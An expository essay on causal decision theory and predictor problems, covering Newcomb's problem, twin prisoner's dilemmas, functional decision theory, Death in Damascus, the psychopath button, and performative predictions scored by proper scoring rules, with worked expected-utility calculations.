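# Causal decision theory and predictors whose predictions affect the world

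## What are predictor problems, and what is acausal influence?

A predictor problem is a decision problem in which a choice and a prediction depend on each other. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In it, a person chooses between boxes whose contents someone has already set based on a prediction of that choice. Philosophers use such cases to test theories of rational choice, while AI researchers have a more practical interest in them. People seldom meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors of their behaviour, but an AI system has code that others can duplicate or inspect, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. AI systems also make predictions that people act on.

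In a predictor problem, the agent may be the one whose choice someone else predicts, or it may be the predictor. A job applicant is in the first position when an employer has set her salary offer by guessing how little she would accept. She would like the guess to have been high, but her decision comes too late to cause it. When the agent is the predictor, its choice is which answer to give, and that answer can affect what happens. For example, a newspaper that forecasts a petrol shortage may cause one by prompting its readers to rush out and buy petrol.

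### Expected utility

Decision theorists usually compare acts by their expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act:

EU(a) = sum over states s of P(s if a) × U(a and s)

The probabilities used to calculate an act's expected utility have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. This ignores that studying makes passing more likely. Suppose he values passing at 10 and the effort of studying at −1, and studying raises his chance of passing from 30% to 80%. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.8 ×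 10 − 1 = 7, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3.

Both sides agree on this much but disagree about what "if" means in the formula, because there are two ways to work out how probable a state is if the agent performs an act.

### Conditioning and intervening

*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl 2013, first presented in 1994) compares observing a barometer at a certain reading with setting it to that reading by hand. Only the observed reading is evidence of a coming storm. Ordinary conditional probability, written P(storm | reading), covers just the observation. For the deliberate act, Pearl writes P(storm | do(reading)).

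Pearl's method for calculating the second quantity uses a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Intervening on a variable means deleting the arrows that point into it, setting its value, and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. An intervention can therefore change only that variable and its direct and indirect effects.

The smallest graph on which the two calculations come apart has three nodes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a woman named Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which she cannot feel. It tends to make her eat a banana on her way to work, and it tends to give her a migraine. The banana has no effect on the migraine:

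banana ← deficiency → migraine

She has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days each probability is 0.1. A banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine is worth −20.

Suppose an observer learns that Cheryl has eaten a banana. Days with both a deficiency and a banana make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the total, and days with a banana but no deficiency make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. So the chance that she has the deficiency is 0.18/0.26, or about 69%, and the chance of a migraine is about 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or 65%. Now suppose that she intervenes and eats the banana whatever her potassium level. This removes the arrow from deficiency to banana, so the chance of a deficiency stays at 20%. The chance of a migraine is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, the same as if she intervenes to skip the banana.

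| Act | P(migraine \| act) | Expected utility, conditioning | P(migraine \| do(act)) | Expected utility, intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the banana | 0.65 | about −12 | 0.26 | −4.2 |
| Skip it | 0.12 | about −2.4 | 0.26 | −5.2 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it, as calculated in the left half of the table. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, as calculated in the right half. Cheryl skips the banana under EDT, at least in its simplest form, but under CDT she eats it and is better off by the value of the banana.

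Most people side with CDT here, but the example doesn't show that EDT is just a confusion. If Cheryl knows that she is intervening, she should no longer think that the three-node graph describes her. In the graph that does describe her, no arrow points into the banana node, and the CDT and EDT calculations give the same answer. Glymour and Meek's *Conditioning and Intervening* similarly argues that much of the whole dispute depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring that event about.

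Stating CDT in terms of interventions also raises a problem. Wolfgang Schwarz considers an agent, such as a robot, whose choice is fully determined by earlier causes. A causal model of such an agent has no room for an intervention in the technical sense, yet robots still face decisions. Around 1980, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis gave versions of CDT that don't use the do-operator. The agent lists the possible states of whatever the act cannot affect, works out how good the act would be in each, and averages the results, weighting them by probabilities that are the same for every act. For Cheryl, the relevant fact outside her control is whether she has the deficiency. Eating the banana is better by 1 either way, so the answer agrees with the one in the table. The versions agree in most cases, and the do-notation is the quickest way to see what CDT ignores.

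### Acausal influence

Cheryl's banana is evidence about something it doesn't affect, because the two share a cause. The same thing can happen when the common cause works through a person's reasoning, but intuitions about those cases are much more divided.

Two sisters grew up together and think so alike that, when asked the same question separately, they give the same answer nine times in ten. They own a cottage with a leaking roof. Each must decide, without talking to the other, whether to send the roofer $60. Each payment buys repairs worth $40 to each sister. If both pay, each comes out $20 ahead. If neither pays, nothing changes. If only one pays, she loses $20 and her sister gains $40. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard problem in game theory in which two people each do better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither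 does.

A sister who conditions on her own choice reasons that the other will probably choose the same way. She expects 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $20 = $16 if she pays and 0.1 × $40 = $4 if she doesn't, so she pays. A sister who follows CDT starts with some probability that the other pays and holds it fixed, since her own decision cannot change it. Whatever that probability is, paying leaves her $20 worse off than not paying, so she keeps her money.

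Acausal influence is a dependence of this kind between a choice and something the choice does not cause, such as an earlier prediction of it or the choice of a copy. Critics dispute the name "influence" because they regard the dependence as mere correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts their case by contrasting efficacious acts, which help bring about a good result, with auspicious ones, which are only signs of it. One sister's payment is a sign that the other pays too, but it does not cause her to pay. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Horwich asks, in terms both sides could accept, whether we should act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether it is enough that the act is highly correlated with something desirable.

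Part of the dispute is about what counts as an intervention. MacDermott and colleagues discuss two programs with identical source code in a prisoner's dilemma, and draw the causal graph in two ways. If intervening on one program's policy means altering only its compiled copy, the other copy stays the same, and the shared source code is a common cause like Cheryl's deficiency. If it means altering how the source code compiles everywhere, both copies change. Pearl's notion of causation is the physical one, on which only the altered copy changes. Those who think the program should cooperate can accept the same physical facts, but use the second graph and say that the program's decision does make a difference to its twin.

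We can describe the dependence without settling any of this. In *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), Stuart Armstrong defines a "linking" between two agents' decisions as a restriction on which pairs of decisions they could reach, such as "both will decide alike" or "they will decide oppositely". A linking is self-confirming if, when both agents believe it, they decide in a way that makes it true. For two identical agents, the first linking is self-confirming, but the second is not, because they respond to the belief in the same way and so decide alike. Armstrong adds that CDT can itself be seen as assuming a self-confirming linking, roughly that the other agent will choose as if the two decisions were independent.

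### Predictions that change what they predict

Predictors usually influence the world through ordinary causation. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) told a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors who believe it withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He called the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy". For example, a forecast of heavy traffic can keep so many drivers at home that the roads stay clear. Researchers now use "performative prediction" for any prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts once people learn of it.

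Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, turn the bank run into a small mathematical model. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. The AI is an oracle, a system that only answers questions and takes no other action. Some researchers have proposed oracles as a safer design for advanced AI, since an oracle does not pursue goals of its own in the world. But publishing an answer is itself an act, and the model describes its effect with a reaction function f, where f(p) is the probability of a run after the newspaper has announced p. In the example,

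f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the newspaper announces 30%, the probability of a run becomes about 25%, so the announcement was too high. If it announces 80%, the probability becomes about 82%, so the announcement was slightly too low. At 10%, 60% and 90%, the last term is zero and the forecast is still correct after people have heard it. These are the fixed points of f, the predictions p for which f(p) = p. A continuous f always has at least one. An accurate forecaster could truthfully announce any of the three, although depositors are much better off when the chance of a run is 10% than when it is 90%.

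Since f describes the effect of the announcement, f(p) has to be the probability of a run under the intervention do(announce p), with the bank's books left as they are. Past records of forecasts and runs wouldn't isolate this effect. Forecasters tend to announce high numbers when the books look bad, and bad books also lead to runs, so the records would mix the effect of the forecast with the effect of the books, just as Cheryl's mornings mix the banana with the deficiency.

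### Scoring a forecast

Such a predictor's incentives depend on how it is rewarded. A scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of forecast and outcome. Assuming the forecast does not affect the outcome, the rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. One strictly proper rule gives the forecaster the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. With the sign reversed, this is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

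Another is the quadratic or Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who reported p then suffers a loss of (y − p)², and lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

When f is constant, q is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The forecaster therefore can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if p = q, so an honest report minimizes expected loss. For example, if q = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.25 for a report of 50%. When people react to the forecast, q becomes f(p), so the report affects both terms and this proof no longer holds.

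Three questions remain about predictors and the agents they predict. What does causal decision theory advise an agent whose choice someone has predicted, and a predictor whose answer can affect the outcome? What changes if a predictor assumes that its answers don't affect other agents' decisions? And when does a predictor have a positive reason to avoid influencing the world, beyond having nothing to gain from influencing it?

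## What does causal decision theory advise when the choice has been predicted?

In Newcomb's problem, a person stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before she arrived, a predictor guessed what she would do and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it guessed that she would one-box. She knows all this and wants as much money as possible.

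In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asked readers to imagine a being whose predictions they have "enormous confidence" in and who, as far as they know, has never been wrong. He gave no exact figure for the predictor's accuracy, but later writers often use one, such as 99%.

| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
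| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The simplest argument for two-boxing is that it dominates one-boxing, meaning it is better in every possible state. Whatever the opaque box contains, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. A friend who could see into the opaque box would want her to take both in either case.

Dominance reasoning needs some restriction, though, because the student who decided that studying was wasted effort also used it. Scientific American (1974) reported that many readers had written letters objecting to its use in Newcomb's problem. They pointed out that the argument assumes the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, but the million is much more likely to be there if the chooser takes only one box. Defenders of CDT, or causalists, reply that causal independence is enough. The student's reasoning fails because studying helps the student pass, whereas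 leaving $1,000 behind doesn't put anything in the other box.

### The two calculations

EDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities. If V(o) is how much the agent values an outcome o, the value of an act a is

V(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o | a) × V(o)

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a rational person asks, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. Their version of CDT replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen:

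U(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(if I did a, o would happen) × V(o)

David Lewis's version averages over states that the act can't affect. In his 1981 statement of it these are dependency hypotheses, each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now:

U(a) = sum over hypotheses K of P(K) × V(a and K)

The two CDT formulas agree if there is always a fact about what outcome each act would have. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives an example where they disagree. Someone offers to sell you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both untrue. Gibbard and Harper's formula gives each a probability of zero, so it values the bet at zero, the same as declining. Lewis's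 hypotheses only have to specify the chances, so his formula gives the right answer, an expected loss of $99.50.

In Newcomb's problem the formulas agree. There are two dependency hypotheses, one for each column of the table. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is there. Then under CDT

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000
U(both boxes) = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of p. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the comparison, and neither does the agent's opinion about what the predictor guessed. (In some other predictor problems that opinion does matter, and CDT's advice can shift as the agent deliberates.)

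Under EDT, p depends on the act. If the predictor is right with probability r whichever act she chooses, then

V(one box) = r × $1,000,000
V(both boxes) = (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better when 2r > 1.001, which means an accuracy above 50.05%.

| Accuracy | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both boxes | CDT advantage of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
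| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | $1,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor may be better at spotting one-boxers than two-boxers. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) shows that the average of the two accuracies then has to exceed 50.05% for the disagreement to arise, so a predictor who does slightly better than a coin toss is enough.

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*. In a 2009 survey, the figures were 31% and 21%, and almost a quarter of respondents said they didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

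### Which agents CDT leaves out

Neither CDT formula assumes that the agent's choice has no effect on other agents. She holds the prediction fixed because nothing she does now can change it. Making the prediction in advance guarantees this, but Lewis points out that a prediction made at the same moment, or even afterwards, would pose the same problem as long as her choice had no effect on it.

Now suppose that the person who fills the opaque box does so after seeing her choice, but makes a mistake 1% of the time. Her choice now causally affects whether the million is there. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as under EDT, so CDT advises her to take only the opaque box.

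*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses this feature of CDT in a story about a seller who charges $1 for boxes that may contain $3. In one variant, the seller watches the buyer and empties the boxes if she sees him choosing at random, such as by tossing a coin. A buyer who follows CDT counts this reaction as an effect of tossing the coin, so he expects to lose about $1 on any box he buys that way and doesn't toss.

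The same reasoning applies to the newspaper that forecasts a bank run. Depositors decide whether to withdraw their money after reading the forecast, so a forecaster who follows CDT has to count their withdrawals among the forecast's effects. Only a modified rule, lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), assumes that the agent's choice affects no other agent's decisions.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

When the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and two-boxers with $11,000. One-boxers question how a theory can be rational if its followers predictably end up poorer. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose, and that they took all the money available. He quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards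 predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer named Chloe similarly tells a one-boxer named Erica that the comparison isn't fair because "you had more money in front of you".

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports this reply with a parallel case. An observer puts $1 million in the opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes and nothing for anyone else. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and green-eyed people take both, the one-boxers get much richer. But they got richer because of their eyes, and each wasted $1,000. Wells thinks the same explanation applies in Newcomb's problem. The predictor might use a brain scan, for example, and reward whatever neural property one-boxers tend to have.

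The parallel isn't perfect. People know their own eye colour before they choose, so taking one box tells them nothing new about it, and EDT agrees with CDT that they should take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's own choice may be her best evidence about the scan.

Lewis didn't think that his reply should convince a one-boxer. Suppose the predictor instead promised a million to anyone he expected to choose irrationally by the standard of EDT. If the irrational choice were one-boxing, then one-boxing would be a near-certain sign of a million, which would make it rational by that standard. The same goes for two-boxing. So unless the reward came as a surprise, no predictor could reward people for choosing irrationally by EDT's standard, as Newcomb's predictor does by CDT's standard. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could make the rational choice the poorer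 one, and Lewis called the result a standoff. *Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument doesn't settle the dispute.

Wells tries to resolve the standoff with a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, with no added benefit. A predictor has guessed which she will do, but the guess affects only a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected her to take it for free. It is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expected her to pay. Otherwise it is on or off at random. She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid looking.

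If the predictor is perfect, someone who follows EDT pays for the box whatever the light shows. When the light is on, paying proves that the box holds the cheque, so paying is worth $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill and is worth about $2,667. When the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000. Over many rounds, paying for the box loses $2,000 on average. The EDT follower can foresee this, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, which leaves her $1,000 down on average. Someone who follows CDT looks, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and ends up $1,000 ahead on average.

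This loss counts against EDT, and unequal opportunities don't explain it. But the follower of EDT loses because she reacts to the light. Before looking, she would prefer to take the box for free whatever the light showed, so the case also gives her a reason to stick to that policy.

### Playing against a copy

Few people will ever meet Newcomb's predictor, but prisoner's dilemmas such as the one between the two sisters are common. Lewis argued in 1979 that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same problem. In his version, two prisoners in separate rooms can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. Each prisoner can therefore take the $1,000 but can't affect whether they receive the million.

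Replacing the other prisoner's choice with a prediction turns this into Newcomb's problem. One way to predict what someone will do is to build a replica of them, put it in a replica of their situation and watch. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position. That person may be a poor replica, but with these payoffs, predictive accuracy above 50.05% is enough for Newcomb's problem.

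The case for cooperating is strongest when the replica is exact. Suppose a program is deterministic, meaning that its inputs fix its output, and its only goal is to maximize its own winnings. Someone runs two copies of it far apart, gives both the same inputs, and offers each the prisoners' choice. Either both copies decline the $1,000 and get a million each, or both take it and get $1,000 each. A program that follows CDT takes the $1,000, because its choice has no effect on the other copy. To reach this answer, it gives weight to outcomes it could work out are impossible, such as winning $1,001,000.

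Cheryl could break the link between bananas and migraines by deciding to eat one whatever her potassium level. The program can't do the same, because any reasoning that changes one copy's decision also changes the other's. Leslie (1991) imagines an exact double in another half of the universe, who throws a stone whenever Leslie does. If Leslie wants a bird killed there, he only has to throw a stone in the right way here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and accepts that it isn't true causation, but thinks it just as good for making sure things get done.

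Lewis would still take the $1,000, however certain he was that both prisoners would decide alike, because his choice would not affect the other prisoner's. He and Leslie disagree about whether an agent should hold the double's act fixed when working out what would happen if she acted differently, even though they could agree on every physical fact about the case.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a rule under which she shouldn't. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would give the best result. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7,336 when they add 6,288 and 1,048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call the dependence of both displays on the same sum "subjunctive dependence".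 They think a prediction and a choice can depend on the agent's decision function in the same way, since an accurate predictor has a model of that function.

Someone who follows FDT therefore cooperates with her twin and takes one box. But she agrees with CDT about Cheryl's banana and about the smoking lesion, a similar case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A lesion doesn't calculate what she will decide. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by pointing out that a follower of CDT would want to bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, because this would cause the predictor to put in the million. She would have no reason to bind herself not to smoke.

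They also reject the reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. They grant that someone could design a problem to reward any rule, even the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to which act the agent will choose, not to how she decides, and any agent can choose to take one box.

MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories using mechanised causal graphs. These add a node for the mechanism behind each ordinary variable. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which fixes what she would do in each situation. In Newcomb's problem the main arrows are

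decision ← decision rule → predictor's mechanism → prediction

The decision and the prediction then together determine the money. Someone who follows EDT conditions on the decision and leaves every arrow in place, so her decision is evidence about her rule, and her rule is evidence about the prediction. Someone who follows CDT intervenes on the decision, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so her choice carries no information about the prediction. Someone who follows FDT intervenes one step earlier, on the rule. Both arrows out of the rule stay in place, so changing the rule changes both the decision and the prediction.

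FDT also treats observations differently from CDT and EDT. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put in the million if and only if she would take one box on seeing it. An agent who follows CDT or EDT conditions on what she sees, so if the million is there, she takes both boxes. Since the predictor usually foresees this, she wins only $11,000 on average, so the "why ain'cha rich?" question applies to EDT as well. An agent who had bound herself to take one box on seeing the million would win about $990,000. Theories on which the agent picks the best rule without conditioning on her observations are called updateless.

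| Theory | Operation | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the decision | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on the decision | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | Intervene on the rule, with physical causes | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervene on the rule, with logical causes | One box | One box | Cooperate |

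Comparing updateless CDT with FDT shows which part of FDT each problem requires. Choosing a rule instead of an act is enough to get the million in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because the rule physically influenced the predictor. Cooperation between twins also requires the graph in which intervening on one program changes both copies.

### Objections to functional decision theory

Nobody knows a general way to determine what such a graph should look like. Experimenters could in principle measure the probabilities that CDT needs by randomly assigning acts to similar agents, provided that no predictor could foresee the assignments. MacDermott and colleagues point out that FDT has no comparable procedure, because such a procedure would require a theory of what one calculation "causes" in another.

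Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the problem is more basic. If a function in fact outputs "one box", then the supposition that it outputs "both boxes" is mathematically false, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including both that the opaque box was empty and that it held a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of such suppositions.

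Schwarz also objects to FDT's advice. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1, and you are certain you will never face such a threat again. Under FDT you should refuse, because blackmailers seldom threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it. Followers of FDT face fewer threats, but followers of CDT do better once they are threatened. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

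In another of Schwarz's cases, followers of FDT are worse off over their whole lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but thinks that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he might never have existed. He values existing, so under FDT he should have children and be miserable. Schwarz suggests that someone who wanted to build an agent that cooperates and resists threats could keep CDT and change what the agent wants. For example, a twin who cares about her clone's prison sentence as much as her own has an ordinary causal reason to stay silent.

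The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows for certain what each available act would bring her should choose the act with the best result. In his example, an agent must take one of two boxes. She can see a bomb in the left one, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected her to go right, and it would have left the box empty if it had expected her to go left. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. As MacAskill explains, under FDT she should take the left box and burn to death, whereas under both CDT and EDT she should pay the $100.

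Defenders of FDT answer that an agent disposed to go left will almost never see a bomb and almost always save $100. This is a good reason to adopt the disposition in advance, if saving $100 is worth the tiny risk of death to her. But someone already looking at the bomb needs a reason to act on the disposition now, and the two sides disagree about whether its earlier advantages provide one.

### Can a causal theorist take one box?

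In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Spohn accepts CDT but argues that it recommends one-boxing. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, but came to think it was self-pitying for rational people to complain that the irrational get the rewards.

The argument is easiest to follow in the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight tonight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you drink it. At noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't form the intention tonight.

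Spohn separates the decision from the act that carries it out. If you really decide before midnight, and part of deciding is refusing to reconsider, then the decision causes both the scanner's reading and tomorrow's drink. Its effects are $10,000 and a few hours of illness, and CDT approves of it. Spohn gives Newcomb's problem the same structure:

prediction ← decision → act

The common cause here is the decision itself, whereas in Cheryl's graph it was a deficiency she couldn't choose. An agent who decides to take one box therefore causes the predictor to put in the million, without any influence travelling backwards in time.

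Spohn's account requires the decision to come before the prediction, but in the usual story the agent deliberates in front of the boxes, after the prediction has been made. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and only discovers this when she reflects, just as people can believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of the account. A causalist who takes both boxes can accept the rest, because CDT already recommends committing to one box before the predictor acts. If someone first hears of the problem when she is in front of the boxes, and really hasn't decided yet, CDT still recommends taking both.

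## When does a predictor make causal decision theory unstable or exploitable?

In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT becomes less confident that the million is there as she becomes surer that she will take both boxes. This never changes CDT's advice, because taking both boxes dominates taking one. In other predictor problems, no act is best in every state. CDT's advice then depends on how likely the agent thinks each state is, and her own choice is evidence about which state is actual.

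### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper. A traveller on the road between Damascus and Aleppo learns that Death is coming for her. Death will go to the city written in his appointment book. He made the entry weeks ago by predicting where she would go, and his predictions are almost never wrong. She can still go to either city, but her choice can't change the entry.

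Fusco (2023) assigns numbers to the case in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and the traveller starts out 60% sure that the book lists Damascus. Under CDT, Aleppo is then worth 6 and Damascus 4, so she sets off for Aleppo.

As she walks, she becomes surer that she will end up in Aleppo. Since Death predicts so well, this is evidence that the book says Aleppo. Let c be her probability of going there. If Death is never wrong, c is also her probability that he is waiting there, so

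U(Aleppo) = 10 × (1 − c)
U(Damascus) = 10 × c

Once she is 70% sure that she is going to Aleppo, Damascus is worth 7 and Aleppo only 3, so CDT favours turning round. If she does, she soon becomes confident that she is going to Damascus, and CDT then favours Aleppo. Whichever city she reaches, she will believe that the other would have saved her. EDT isn't unstable in this way, because she almost certainly dies in whichever city she conditions on choosing. Both cities are therefore worth about zero, and she may go to either.

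### The psychopath button

In Damascus, the two options are equally bad, so it's hard to say that CDT gives the wrong advice. Andy Egan published a case in 2007 in which one option seems clearly wrong. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live alongside them than die. He thinks he probably isn't a psychopath, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

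Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, his own death is worth −90, and leaving things as they are is worth 0. He thinks he is a psychopath with probability 95% if he presses and 5% if he doesn't. If c is his probability of pressing, his overall probability of being a psychopath is 0.05 + 0.9c. Pressing doesn't turn anyone into a psychopath, so CDT uses this overall figure:

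U(press) = 10 × (0.95 − 0.9c) − 90 × (0.05 + 0.9c)
= 5 − 90c

If Paul starts out sure that he won't press, c is zero and pressing is worth 5, so CDT seems to tell him to press. Under EDT, pressing is worth −85. Egan concluded that CDT gives the wrong advice.

### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Many causalists reply that Paul shouldn't act on his first calculation, because his growing inclination to press tells him something about himself that he should take into account first. Brian Skyrms turned this idea into a procedure in 1990. The agent compares the value of each act with the average value of all her acts, weighted by how likely she is to perform them. She then becomes a little more likely to perform the acts that are better than average. This changes her beliefs about what the predictor did, so she calculates again, and she continues until nothing changes and she is in a deliberational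 equilibrium.

Under one of the rules that Skyrms considers, the excess of an act is the amount by which it beats the average, or zero if it doesn't. The agent's new probability for the act is

(k × old probability + its excess) / (k + sum of all excesses)

where a larger k makes her change her mind more slowly. Take k = 10. The traveller starts with a 40% probability of going to Aleppo. The average value is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8, so Aleppo's excess is 1.2 and its new probability is 5.2/11.2, or 46%. Another round brings it to 48%, and it approaches 50%, where each city is worth 5. For Paul, the equilibrium is where 5 − 90c = 0, which gives a 1 in 18 chance of pressing. He then thinks there is a 10% chance that he is a psychopath.

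Causalists disagree about what an agent should do in equilibrium. In Skyrms's theory, the traveller can choose at random with the equilibrium probabilities, if she has a way to randomize. Frank Arntzenius holds that decision theory only tells her what state of mind to be in, while James Joyce thinks she may pick either act once she has used all her evidence. Schwarz denies that CDT tells Paul to press, and says he should become undecided and unsure whether he is a psychopath.

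Under these proposals, CDT no longer advises Paul to press, but it doesn't advise him not to either. On Joyce's view he may still press, and an onlooker who saw him do it would be 95% sure that he was about to die. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also defends CDT by appealing to what causalists already accept about Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers already accept that an act can be right even though performing it is terrible news. But a two-boxer still thinks she chose correctly after choosing, whereas Paul will think that pressing was a mistake, even by CDT's standard.

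### A bet that CDT accepts and loses

An unstable agent may also be exploitable. In the basic version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's story, a seller offers a buyer two boxes for $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both think her prediction is right with probability 75%, and he cannot randomize his choice in a way she couldn't foresee.

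Let p1 and p2 be the buyer's probabilities that the seller expected him to buy box 1 or box 2, and p0 his probability that she expected him to buy neither. Box 1 contains money unless she expected him to buy it, so

P(money in box 1) = p0 + p2
P(money in box 2) = p0 + p1

The three probabilities add up to 1, so the two boxes' chances of holding $3 add up to 1 + p0. At least one box therefore has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it.

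But the box he buys is empty 75% of the time, so he loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1). He can foresee this, and once he has bought the box, he will agree that it is probably worth less than he paid. Under EDT, buying either box has an expected value of −$0.25 from the start, so someone who follows EDT buys neither.

A two-boxer who ends up poorer in Newcomb's problem can say that she never had a chance at the million. The buyer lacks this excuse, since he could have walked away without losing anything. But he can say that there was always a box worth buying, because the seller leaves at most one box empty and so at least one holds $3. A friend who could see inside the boxes would tell him to buy one, though usually not the one he is about to choose.

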